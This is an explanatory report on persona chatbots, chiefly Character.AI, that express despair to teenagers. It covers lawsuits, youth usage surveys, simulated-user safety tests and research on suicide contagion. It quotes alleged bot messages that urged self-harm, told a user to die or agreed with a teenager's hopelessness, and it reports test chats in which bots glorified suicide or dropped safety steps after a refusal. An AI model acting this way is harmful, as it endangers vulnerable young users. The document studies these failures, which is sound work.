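# Persona chatbots that express despair to teenagers, and what their developers owe

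## What is a persona chatbot, and what counts as expressing despair?

A persona chatbot uses a language model to speak as a particular character. The character may be invented for the app, taken from fiction or based on a real person. Users type or, in some apps, talk aloud, and the character answers. Teenagers use these apps for role-play, company and advice. Since 2024, parents and at least one American state have sued over these apps, alleging that characters harmed young users and in some cases encouraged suicide.

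Part of that dispute concerns despairing output, meaning a bot's message that presents life as hopeless or suicide as an answer, for either the character or the user. The term refers only to the text, not to whether software can feel. The Jed Foundation (2026), an American suicide-prevention charity, directs anyone in crisis to call, text or chat with the 988 Lifeline, or to text HOME to 741-741 to reach the Crisis Text Line. Outside the United States, a local emergency number or national crisis line can help.

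### Choosing a character, or writing one

The best-known persona app is Character.AI. Two former Google engineers founded its developer, the California company Character Technologies, in 2021. The company released Character.AI to the public in September 2022 and added a phone app the next year. In a lawsuit against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) said that more than 20 million people used Character.AI each month.

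A new user first picks a character to talk to. The characters range from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities such as Elon Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Protect Young Eyes, a group that reviews apps for parents, also mentions Albert Einstein and Sherlock Holmes.

A user who finds no suitable character can write one. All Things How's *How to Use Character AI* describes the form, which has fields for a name, a greeting and who may see the character. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) also mentions a description and a "definition" in its order on a mother's lawsuit against the company. (The court took its facts from the mother's complaint, which the rules required it to assume were true at that early stage.) The name, description, greeting and any sample dialogue make up the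 character definition, the text that sets which character the model plays.

Only some of the text on a character's page reaches the model. Storychat, another persona app, has a guide for authors that sorts the fields by how much they affect the character's performance. The definition has the biggest effect, the first message has a large effect, and the scenario and example dialogue also matter. The biographies on the public profile, which are for people browsing, have no effect. On an app like this, a parent who checks the profile of a child's favourite character may see little of the text that governs the character's replies.

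The character's lines come from a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Given a character definition and a conversation, it produces a likely next line for that character, a word or part of a word at a time.

Each time the user sends a message, the app gives the model the character definition and as much of the chat so far as will fit. The app then adds the model's reply to the chat, so the user's messages and the character's earlier replies both influence later ones. If the conversation has turned bleak, the model is continuing bleak text. The model's training also affects its replies, and the Florida complaint alleges that it affects them more than anything a character's author writes.

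Users can also write a persona for themselves, with a name and role that the character uses when addressing them. The chats look like those in an ordinary messaging app. The Florida complaint describes characters that stammer, say "Uhm", and show an ellipsis while they appear to type. It alleges that many, when asked, insist they are real people.

A general assistant such as ChatGPT runs on the same sort of model as a persona chatbot, but by default it speaks as software and helps with whatever task comes up. A persona chatbot speaks as a character, and users come mostly for that role-play. It breaks character if it speaks as software, for instance to point a user to help. The two categories overlap, since users can ask an assistant to play a part and persona apps host characters who present themselves as therapists. Still, a hopeless message from an assistant is plainly a fault, whereas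 one from a melancholy vampire may be what the character's author wanted. This makes despairing output harder to define and prevent on a persona app.

### What "marketed to teenagers" can mean

Whether developers aimed these apps at teenagers depends on what counts as aiming. Age ratings are the plainest evidence. Character.AI was rated 12+ before August 2024, according to the Florida order. A mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her teenage son downloaded the app in 2023, when Apple's store gave it that rating and presented it as fun and safe. Later ratings differed between stores, with Protect Young Eyes finding 17+ in Apple's and "Teen" in Google's. The company sets a minimum age of 13, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Character.AI*, an Australian regulator's guide to the app. Ratings indicate what ages the app supposedly suits, but they are weaker evidence that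 anyone sought young customers.

The characters themselves bear more directly on whether Character.AI set out to recruit children. Kentucky alleges that the company offered characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, all programmes for small children, and cites Disney's 2025 demand that the company remove Disney's characters. But users write many of the characters, so a cartoon puppy may be on the site more because a user liked it and the company was willing to leave it up than because the company planned to recruit children.

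It is harder to tell whether a chatbot is advertised to minors. The slogan "AI that feels alive", which the Australian regulator quotes, could appeal to anyone. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) and some twenty allied groups complained that Character.AI and Meta AI were among the most used and advertised chatbots for creating characters, but heavy advertising isn't necessarily aimed at minors.

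Another sense depends on who actually uses the chatbot. A developer who knows that many users are 14 has reason to plan for them, even if it advertised to a different audience. This sense probably matters most in deciding what a developer should have foreseen.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. They can still make videos and stories with characters. Kentucky alleges that children get round the restriction by entering a false birthdate.

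### How many teenagers use them

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions differ widely, mostly because researchers ask different questions. The highest comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group. Its announcement, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, reports that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and over half used one at least a few times a month. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the sample was nationally representative, with 1,060 respondents aged 13 to 17.

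The survey used "companion" broadly, however. According to slides by Robb, an author of the survey, its wording included chatting about one's day, talking through feelings, customising a digital companion and role-playing with fictional characters. A teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably have answered yes.

The figure is much lower when researchers ask teenagers about named products. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these, 64% used chatbots of some kind and 59% had used ChatGPT, but only 9% had used Character.AI. Character.AI use was 14% in households with incomes under $75,000 and 7% in richer ones. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on the same survey, reports that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation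 and 12% for emotional support or advice. Pew finished its interviews on 9 October 2025, some weeks before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, so the 9% may no longer hold.

Surveys from 2026 tend to ask about purposes, and they reach younger children:

- In March 2026, 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who used any AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Only 5% of all the children would take such problems to a chatbot first.
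- Among 9- to 12-year-olds that survey put chatbot use at 58%. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives a lower figure, nearly half, from Common Sense data published in the autumn.
- More than one in ten of the 5,500 students whom the Jed Foundation surveyed talked to AI for companionship, and nearly three in five had used it when sad, stressed or lonely. All came from schools in the foundation's own programmes, so they may not be typical.
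- The share of people aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for help with low or anxious moods was 19.2%, up from 13.1% in a survey a year earlier, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026). Of those, 63% had told nobody.
- Abroad, Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, as reported by Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

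Roughly one American teenager in ten had used the leading persona app by late 2025. A larger share brings small talk or troubles to some chatbot, with defensible estimates ranging from one in eight to nearly three in four, depending on the question.

In the Jed Foundation's data, students who turned to AI for company or comfort also reported more past suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Clinicians usually call such thoughts suicidal ideation, which means thinking about, considering or planning suicide. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use worsens students' mental health or whether students already in distress are more likely to seek it out.

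### Five kinds of despairing output

The examples below are inventions.

- The character voices its own hopelessness. A disgraced knight says: "I stopped expecting anything from life long ago." Nothing here is about the user. The worry is a reader who identifies with the knight, or takes his gloom for wisdom.
- The character says that it will suffer or harm itself if the user leaves. "If you log off now, I don't know what I'll do to myself." A young user may stay out of guilt, and the line also treats self-harm as a natural answer to being alone.
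- The character agrees with the user's hopelessness. A user writes that nothing will ever change, and the character replies: "You're right. It won't." The word "death" need not appear.
- The character encourages or invites the user to die. A ghost asks: "Why stay among the living?" This is the gravest kind, and it can sound affectionate.
- The character depicts suicide within a story and makes it look like an answer. The narrator ends a tale of a prince's suicide with: "At last he was at peace." The prince is fictional, but the telling makes death a relief.

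One message can fall under several of these. Messages are also harder to classify when the user is playing a character. When the ghost says "you", it may mean the pirate the user is playing or the 15-year-old at the keyboard. Often a reader can tell which only from the earlier messages, and sometimes it is unclear even then.

### Sad fiction and missed crises

An output expresses despair if it presents life as hopeless or suicide as an answer. Sadness alone does not qualify. A widow character who says "I still lay two places at the table" is grieving, and she could even describe a suicide in the family and the harm it did without meeting the definition. A filter that removed every such line would also remove stories about people who came through a crisis, and those stories may protect readers.

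A chatbot playing a knight may say something hopeless, then find a reason to go on two scenes later. This case is hard to classify because the hopeless line was part of a story of recovery. Someone who rates messages one at a time will count the line as expressing despair, but someone who reads the whole chat may not.

Missing a crisis is a different problem from expressing despair. Suppose a user writes, out of role, that she wants to die, and a chatbot playing a knight carries on describing a tournament. The reply expresses no despair, but it fails to respond to her, and general assistants can fail in the same way. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 61% of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI said that no chatbot had ever given them information about where to find mental health support. This figure doesn't measure missed crises, since many of those conversations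 were presumably about ordinary troubles, but the share was still 52% among the lonelier children.

Studies that blur these categories produce figures that can't be compared. A study that marks every reply without a helpline number as harmful will report a far higher rate than one that counts only encouragement to die. Survey questions about bad experiences are broader still. Axios reports that 34% of teenagers who use companions had felt uncomfortable with something a bot had said or done, but that could include sexual remarks and insults as well as expressions of hopelessness. The type of output also determines which older research applies. Research on suicide contagion, a rise in suicidal thoughts or acts after exposure to another's suicide or a portrayal of one, deals largely with news and drama. It is most relevant when a chatbot portrays suicide in a story, and less so when it agrees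 with a particular user that her life will not improve, which a newspaper cannot do.

Encouraging someone to die is an act in law, and courts generally treat acts more severely than failures to help. If a chatbot threatens self-harm whenever a user tries to leave, a plaintiff could cite the threat as evidence of a design defect, a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Suicide in a chatbot's story is most like suicide in a novel or film, where a free-speech defence is strongest. The defendants in the Florida case argued that the First Amendment bars all of the mother's claims and that Character.AI is not a product under product liability law. A statute that requires apps to show crisis resources to users who mention suicide would address cases where a chatbot misses a user's crisis, but it would not change the hopeless knight.

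## What have these bots said to young people, and how often?

Plaintiffs have quoted characters that talked with teenagers about hurting themselves, urged self-harm and, according to one user, told that user to die. Researchers have also run tens of thousands of test chats with a language model playing a distressed user, and the two companion apps they tried often gave harmful replies. But nobody outside the companies can say how often real teenagers receive such messages. Readers in the United States who find this material distressing can call, text or chat with the 988 Lifeline.

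### Messages quoted in the lawsuits

The best-known exchanges come from the Florida lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, who began using Character.AI in April 2023, at age 14. His mother's account remains an allegation because no jury ruled on it. Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters.

He talked mostly to characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*. In one exchange, which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took from the complaint, he told a character he felt meaningless but would keep living for her sake, then asked her not to hurt herself "either". The character replied, "I promise I won't, my love", and asked him to promise in return to stay loyal and ignore other women.

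The word "either" is ambiguous. The character may have spoken earlier of hurting itself, or the boy may only have been matching the promise he had just made. The reply contained no threat, and on its face it discouraged self-harm. But it let a 14-year-old go on believing that software might hurt itself, and it tied his reassurance to a demand for loyalty. The chatbot could have removed that worry by breaking character for one sentence.

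In an undated journal entry, he also wrote that when he and the character were apart, both of them would "get really depressed and go crazy". This is the closest the court's summary comes to showing a character expressing its own despair, but it is his description of the bot's mood. The character may have told him it felt this way, or he may have imagined it.

The Kentucky Attorney General recounts the case in the state's own lawsuit and alleges that the character echoed the suicidal thoughts the boy expressed. If so, the character was agreeing with a user's hopelessness.

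In his last messages, in February 2024, he promised the character that he would "come home". The character asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came right away, it urged him to. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

Whether those messages invited him to die depends on the rest of the chat. They don't mention death, and a model continuing a love story could have produced them. In the earlier exchange, he had connected getting back to the character with staying alive. But his mother's case rested on the whole history, in which he had told the same character about his suicidal thoughts. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and we can't tell from a transcript how much a character contributed.

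Kentucky's lawsuit contains blunter messages. The state filed it in January 2026 with many passages blacked out, then released the full text in October. According to Horwitz, a user emailed Character.AI's help centre in March 2025 to report an aggressive chatbot that had allegedly called them "just a kid", mocked the idea of getting help and told them to end their life. In other chats from 2025, one bot allegedly insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended a dangerous way to lose weight. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was considering self-harm.

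Telling someone to die is the gravest kind of despairing output. The other two messages are harmful but don't clearly meet the definition. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the filing does not give every recipient's age, though the state alleges that at least some were children. After the January filing, a company spokesperson said the company was reviewing the allegations and that users' safety was its highest priority. The spokesperson added that the company had gone further than the law requires by removing open-ended chat for minors, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

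In December 2024, families in Texas similarly alleged that characters encouraged an autistic 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that he could kill his parents for limiting his screen time (Bloomberg Government, *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder*, 2024). According to Tech.co's *Chatbot Told Our Child to Kill Us, Say Parents in Lawsuit*, a bot described self-harm favourably to him, and he hurt himself after its response convinced him that his family did not love him. If that is accurate, the character's message was hopeless in a narrower way, because it concerned the people most likely to help him.

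The case of Juliana Peralta, who died in November 2023 aged 13, is mainly about a missed crisis. Her parents sued in Colorado in September 2025. The character she was closest to, Hero, came from a video game and told her how much it loved her, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. In October 2023 she explicitly warned Hero of suicide. Kentucky also cites a *60 Minutes* report that she mentioned her intention 55 times without the app alerting her parents or seeking help for her. An affectionate character that continues a romance can fail a child as badly as one that expresses despair, and this account does not depend on Hero having said anything hopeless.

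Some characters have a gloomy theme. Users have made millions of bots, some of them based on concepts such as "the goth" and "unrequited love", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. It is hard to tell from such a name what the character will say, and a teenager may simply enjoy talking to it. Kentucky describes a worse case, in which a journalist using the account of a self-declared 16-year-old found a character that promoted an eating disorder. It was one of many such characters with tens of thousands of interactions. The problem with these characters starts in their definitions, before the user types anything, and the same would be true of a character built around suicide.

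Lawyers pick the excerpts that help their case, so these messages don't show how often bots say such things. The Kentucky Attorney General says people chat on Character.AI for more than 2 billion minutes a month, and that the site had over 100 million characters by August 2025. With that much use, the quoted messages could be rare accidents or examples of something common.

### Test chats with users in crisis

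Researchers have to run the chats themselves to get a rate. The most relevant attempt is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

In one study, a language model played six users, including a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy. Each user came in two versions, one with suicidal ideation but no plan and one with a plan. The simulated users talked to three characters on Character.AI (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader"), to another companion app, Replika, and to four general assistants. Each version of each user talked to each chatbot ten times, which made 960 chats of 20 turns each.

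A second language model then read the transcripts and flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including shaming the user, taking the place of professional care, and glorifying suicide. One reply could receive several flags. The table shows the share of chats with at least five flags and the average number of flags per chat for validating harmful beliefs.

| System | Chats with five or more flags | Validating harmful beliefs, user without a plan | Validating harmful beliefs, user with a plan |
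|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 3.62 | 2.32 |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 86.7% | 1.35 | 2.17 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 1.93 | 4.28 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 0.75 | 2.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per chat, and the general assistants averaged 5.0. When the user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, 5.4% of companion chats contained a crisis referral of any kind, compared with 82.9% of assistant chats.

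Both simulated teenagers fared worse on the companion apps than with the assistants. The 13-year-old girl's chats on the companion apps averaged 9.5 flags when she had no plan and 16.0 when she had one, compared with 6.2 in both cases with the assistants. The 17-year-old boy's chats averaged 11.6 and 18.3 on the companion apps, and 3.0 and 5.1 with the assistants. Character.AI had already closed open-ended chat to declared minors when Liao and colleagues did this work in mid-2026, so the Character.AI results suggest what a teenager might meet after getting past the age check.

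Most of the flags do not mark despairing output. A bot that acts as a substitute therapist is at fault, but it may be cheerful throughout. Three of the nine behaviours come close to the definition: validating harmful beliefs, glorifying or normalising suicide, and moving the user towards acting. On the companion apps, these three account for about a fifth of all flags when the user had no plan and about a third when the user had one. The distinction matters when comparing bots. In the table, Grok's overall score is as bad as Replika's, but Grok validated harmful beliefs less than half as often, and many of its flags were for drawing users away from other people.

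In 170 (71%) of the 240 companion chats with a user who had a suicide plan, the judging model flagged at least one instance of the most serious behaviour: glorifying suicide, moving the user towards it or giving harmful instructions. These figures cover users of all ages.

A kind-sounding character did not protect users. With users who had a plan, the best friend averaged 21.2 flags per chat, slightly more than the bully. In one chat, it approved of an elderly widow's preparations for suicide while narrating its own thoughts in the style of a novel. In another, the user described a plan throughout, but the app's content filter did not interrupt until the 18th turn, and the chat then resumed.

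General assistants also sometimes agreed with hopeless users. Gemini treated the simulated girl's wish to disappear as an understandable wish for peace and offered no crisis resource in that reply. In the same scenario, Claude and GPT-5.5 asked in their first replies whether she was thinking of hurting herself.

These percentages depend heavily on the judging model, GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as one of the assistants it scored. Six experts reviewed and largely endorsed the definitions of the behaviours, but they did not check how the model scored actual replies. The gap between companion apps and the safest assistants is probably too wide for judging errors to explain, but the exact rates are less reliable.

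### Counting replies instead of chats

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an allegiance to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. On Replika, the bot played each user's boyfriend or girlfriend. After some introductory conversation, the users raised risky subjects across 25 scenarios. A language model judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. When the researchers repeated the procedure on Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were judged harmful.

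Replika did better on suicide than its total suggests. In the scenario about passive suicidal thoughts, 6.2% of its replies were harmful, and none were in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts. (The published percentages fit about 32 replies per scenario, so 6.2% would be two replies.) For the depressed users, the rate of harmful replies was highest, at 46.9%, when they talked about withdrawing from other people. Replika told one of them, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." The reply sounds kind and doesn't mention death, but it confirms a depressed person's belief that other people are not worth the effort.

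One team found few harmful replies about suicide on Replika, while another found five or more flags in three-quarters of its chats. These findings can both be right, because a 20-turn chat gives a bot many chances to be flagged, and Liao and colleagues counted faults that a yes-or-no judge could let pass, such as standing in for a therapist. Replika may also have changed between the two tests. Neither number is a general rate of harm on the app, and quoting either without its unit would mislead.

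The two studies agree more closely on how the harm happens, which is usually that the bot goes along with whatever the user says, including that life is not worth living. Juneja and Lomidze classed 90.9% of Replika's replies as supporting or mirroring the user, which is harmless when the user is talking about a hobby. When a user stated an intention to do something dangerous, 71.8% of Replika's supportive replies were harmful, compared with 60.3% of Character.AI's. Open hostility of the sort Kentucky quotes seems much rarer in these tests, although the bully character produced plenty of it.

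### Teenagers who hint, refuse and push back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest test with simulated teenagers, covered general chatbots rather than companion apps. It ran 32,555 chats between 18 chatbots and simulated users aged 13 to 17. It reached the chatbots through developers' interfaces, so the results describe how such models treat teenagers before anyone adds a character or an app's own filters.

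Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios. The team produced 983 versions of these by changing how the teenager behaved. For example, the teenager might state a worry outright or only hint at it, and might accept an offer of help or turn it down. A language model scored the chats on 22 safety criteria. A chatbot failed a criterion for a scenario if it failed that criterion in any version of the scenario.

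With no special instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the time. The failure rate dropped to 24.9% when the researchers added a prompt saying that the user was a teenager and telling the chatbot to put safety first and avoid emotional dependence. Emotional-dependence failures fell the most, from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the prompt. When self-harm came up, the failure rate stayed close to 75%.

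These are missed crises, but they matter here because a hopeless teenager is likely to hint at distress and refuse help, and the chatbots handled refusal badly. Without the prompt, emotional-dependence failures rose by 17.6 percentage points when the teenager declined outside support. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models record before they reply, and found cases in which a model identified a risk and then dropped a required step, usually because the teenager had already said no. Detecting distress is evidently not enough, and Liao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Grok, which recognised the danger in 85% of its chats and still had one of the worst scores.

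*SAFE-Teen* has stronger checks on its judging model than the companion-app study does. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 chats, and the model matched their majority view on 91% of ratings. But most of those ratings concerned only whether a criterion applied. Agreement was lower on whether a reply was good enough.

Child-safety groups have run less statistical tests. The Kentucky Attorney General quotes two 2025 risk assessments by Common Sense Media. One, from April, concluded that Character.AI's bots form emotional bonds with users but lack effective guardrails. The other, from November, covered chatbots used for mental health support and warned that they miss signs of crisis and that their empathetic tone may delay real help. For the *60 Minutes* broadcast, which aired that December, researchers entered a false age on Character.AI, clicked past a suicide-help message and kept chatting. The test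 shows that a determined child could do the same, but not how many do.

### Despair that the bot voices first

None of these studies reports how often a bot expresses despair before the user does, and no such figure seems to exist. In all three large tests, the simulated user raises the problem and the judge scores the bot's response. Such tests can catch a character that agrees with a hopeless user, but they are poorly suited to finding one that opens a conversation with a contented 14-year-old by saying that nothing matters, or that threatens to harm itself when she says goodnight.

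The closest evidence is about tone. Juneja and Lomidze ran an emotion classifier over the bots' lines and found that Replika's were mostly curious (39.8%) or caring (20.7%), while Character.AI's were most often neutral (46.9%), then caring. The bots therefore probably don't usually express gloom unprompted. But the classifier assigned each line a single emotion, and a line can be caring in tone while agreeing that life is hopeless. The Replika accounts were also set up for romance, and a bot with a brooding persona might have scored quite differently.

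Measuring how often characters raise hopelessness first would take a different study design. The simulated users would need to start out in ordinary spirits, and the characters would have to be ones that teenagers actually choose, including gloomy ones. Researchers would then record who mentioned hopelessness first and whether the remark was about the character or the user. Liao and colleagues tested three characters, one kind, one cruel and one clinical, on a site that hosts many millions, so their results cannot be generalized to the rest.

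Simulated chats may also differ from real ones. A language model playing a teenager may keep talking about suicide for 20 turns when a real teenager would joke, change the subject or log off. Clinicians rated Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers as realistic, but no adolescents checked them. A short test also cannot reproduce a long attachment. Sewell Setzer used Character.AI for about ten months, and by then his character's replies drew on a shared story that no test account has. That shared story could make real chats safer or more dangerous than simulated ones.

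The apps also change, sometimes within weeks. After Kentucky's full complaint was released, a technology journalist tried to reproduce the messages it quotes and could not (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Those chats dated from 2025, and the company had since added crisis tools and restricted minors. One person's attempt is weak evidence of safety, particularly since Liao and colleagues had found harmful replies common on the same app only months before. Character Technologies is also now in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general have warned that a buyer could reverse its voluntary limits on minors (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*).

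## Do suicidal thoughts and acts spread through news and fiction?

Test chats can show what a character is likely to write, but not how reading it affects a teenager. The closest long-standing research is on suicide contagion from news and drama. Suicides seem to rise by roughly a tenth in the month after news of a celebrity's suicide. The evidence on fiction is much more limited and relies heavily on one television series, whose effects researchers still dispute. Stories of people who got through a crisis may do some good. Readers in the United States who find this subject distressing can call or text 988.

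Worry about imitative suicide goes back at least to 1774, when Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero dies by suicide. People linked it to deaths among young men, and some countries banned it. In 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim doubted that imitation was common enough to change a society's suicide rate. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021) dates the first evidence to the contrary to 1974, when the American sociologist David Phillips found that suicides rose after the *New York Times* reported on a suicide. Phillips called this the Werther effect.

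### News of a celebrity's death

Most of this research compares the number of suicides before and after a news story, using daily, weekly or monthly counts for a whole country or region. The better studies work out the long-term trend and seasonal pattern from the earlier counts, then project both forward to estimate how many suicides would have happened without the story. Dividing the actual number by the expected number gives a rate ratio. A ratio of 1.13 means 13% more suicides than expected.

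*Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* (Pitman, Fink and Whitley, 2021) compared predicted and actual suicides after the death of the American actor Robin Williams in August 2014. The model predicted 1,949 suicides in England and Wales from August to December, and there were 2,051, about 5% more. Chance variation in monthly counts could explain a difference that small. Similar studies in the United States, Canada and Australia had found rises of about 10%.

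One result of either kind proves little, so reviewers pool them. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, found 31 usable studies and based their main estimates on the 20 with fewer flaws:

- After reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 8% to 18%. Fourteen studies contributed, and they typically followed events for four weeks.
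- Where reports named the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (interval 18% to 44%, from 11 studies).
- For coverage of suicide in general, each extra article made almost no difference (a ratio of 1.002, with an interval from 0.997 to 1.008). This came from only five studies, most of which looked just a day or so ahead.

Simply mentioning suicide therefore doesn't appear to be dangerous. But the studies of general coverage grouped hopeful articles with lurid ones, so harm from some could have cancelled out benefit from others.

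The 13% rise is also an average of very different results, about 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of politicians and other public figures. It applies to whole populations, not to teenagers specifically. The reviewers chose whole-population results because researchers who test many age groups may report only the most striking results.

### Film and television

A persona chatbot's character is usually more like someone in a drama than a celebrity in the news, and there is weaker evidence that people imitate suicides in drama than suicides in the news. According to an earlier review that Domaradzki cites, studies of real deaths were about four times as likely to find imitation as studies of fictional ones.

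Many of the researchers who reviewed the news studies also wrote the main review of fiction, *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021). It includes 12 studies, six that counted suicides and six that counted attempts. The researchers rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design, such as ignoring a long-term trend, had distorted the result. They rated only two studies in each group as at moderate risk, and the other eight as at serious risk.

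Pooling the two better studies of suicides gave a rise of 18%, with an interval from 9% to 27%. Adding the four weaker studies left the estimate at 18% but widened the interval to between no change and a 40% rise. For attempts, the two better studies gave a rise of 33%, but the data were also consistent with anything from a 16% fall to a doubling.

Both of the better studies of suicides examined *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series about the suicide of a 17-year-old girl. The 18% is therefore an estimate for one series and provides little evidence about fiction in general. Two members of the review team had led those two studies, and one of them helped rate the studies for bias. The ratings may still be right, but ratings by an outside team would have been more persuasive.

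Studies of older dramas had mixed results, perhaps because the stories differed so much. Researchers found more deaths by the method shown after a German series about a student's suicide was broadcast in 1981, and again after it was repeated in 1982. There was no clear rise in deaths after *The Befrienders*, a BBC series about the volunteers of the Samaritans, a British helpline charity. Only one of its 11 episodes ended in a suicide.

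A 1996 episode of the BBC hospital drama *Casualty* provides rare evidence linking what people watched to what they did. In the week after it aired, hospitals saw 17% more cases of the kind of self-harm it depicted. A fifth of the patients researchers questioned said the episode had influenced their decision, Domaradzki reports.

Another reviewer, Christopher Ferguson, concluded in 2019 that fiction has no such effect. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that he combined laboratory experiments with national death counts, treated depressive symptoms and suicides as comparable, and left out several important studies. These are serious faults, but an estimate drawn from a single series is not enough to show that fiction in general does have this effect.

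### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why* on 31 March 2017. Suicide-prevention groups objected that the series showed a girl's suicide graphically and made seeking help look futile. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) examined monthly suicides in the United States from 2013 to 2017.

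In April 2017 the suicide rate among 10- to 17-year-olds was 29% higher than expected from the earlier trend and the season (interval 9% to 53%). It reached 0.57 per 100,000, the highest monthly rate in the five years. A second forecasting method gave an estimate of 195 extra deaths by the end of December. Adult suicides and homicides did not jump in April. Homicides are a useful check because a wider social change might have increased both kinds of death.

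Two findings fit poorly with the idea that the series caused the rise. The researchers had expected a larger effect on girls because the main character is a girl, but the rate rose 35% among boys, while the 15% rise among girls could have been due to chance. The overall rate was also above the forecast in March, before almost anyone could have watched the series.

In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), Romer attributed the rise in suicides to trends that were already under way. The suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 19 had been increasing since 2008, and between 2016 and 2017 it rose by 20% among young men in that group, which is too much to attribute to one television programme.

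The shape of the assumed trend can change how many deaths seem unexplained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country records 100, 102, 106 and 112 deaths in four successive months. A straight line fitted to these figures predicts 115 for the fifth month, while a curve that continues the acceleration predicts 120. If 120 people then die, five deaths are unexplained under the first forecast and none under the second.

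Romer subtracted a curved trend from the boys' figures and a straight one from the girls'. He also removed autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's figure to depend on those just before it. The boys' figures still rose in April, but no more than in March, and they did not rise significantly across the three months after the release. The girls' figures rose slightly in April but not in March, as would be expected if the series were contagious, though this rise could also have been chance. He concluded that the series may have affected girls, but found no evidence that it affected boys.

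Romer's approach has its own weakness, because it fitted the trend to all five years, including the nine months after the release. If the series did cause deaths, they would have raised the fitted trend, and subtracting that trend would have hidden part of the effect.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that both their methods accounted for trend and season, whereas Romer had ignored season. They pointed out that Netflix had run trailers throughout March, and that a teenage boy in the series also attempts suicide. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer answered that their forecasting method could extend a trend only in a straight line. He added that searches and social media posts showed little public reaction until April. Romer's argument about March is stronger, because it is hard to believe that a trailer affected boys as much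 as the whole series did.

Another American analysis fits the contagion account better. In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues examined suicides at ages 10 to 19, using data from 1999 onward. From April to June 2017, suicides were 22% higher than expected among girls and 12% higher among boys, with no rise at older ages. When the researchers transformed the data to make it less skewed, the three-month results remained statistically significant, but the April results for each sex narrowly did not.

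Romer later analyzed weekly deaths from 2013 to 2018. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings*, suicide among young people appeared to follow the school year, and this seasonal pattern, along with other factors, explained the apparent effect of the series. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues continued the exchange in a *Letter to the Editor* (2024).

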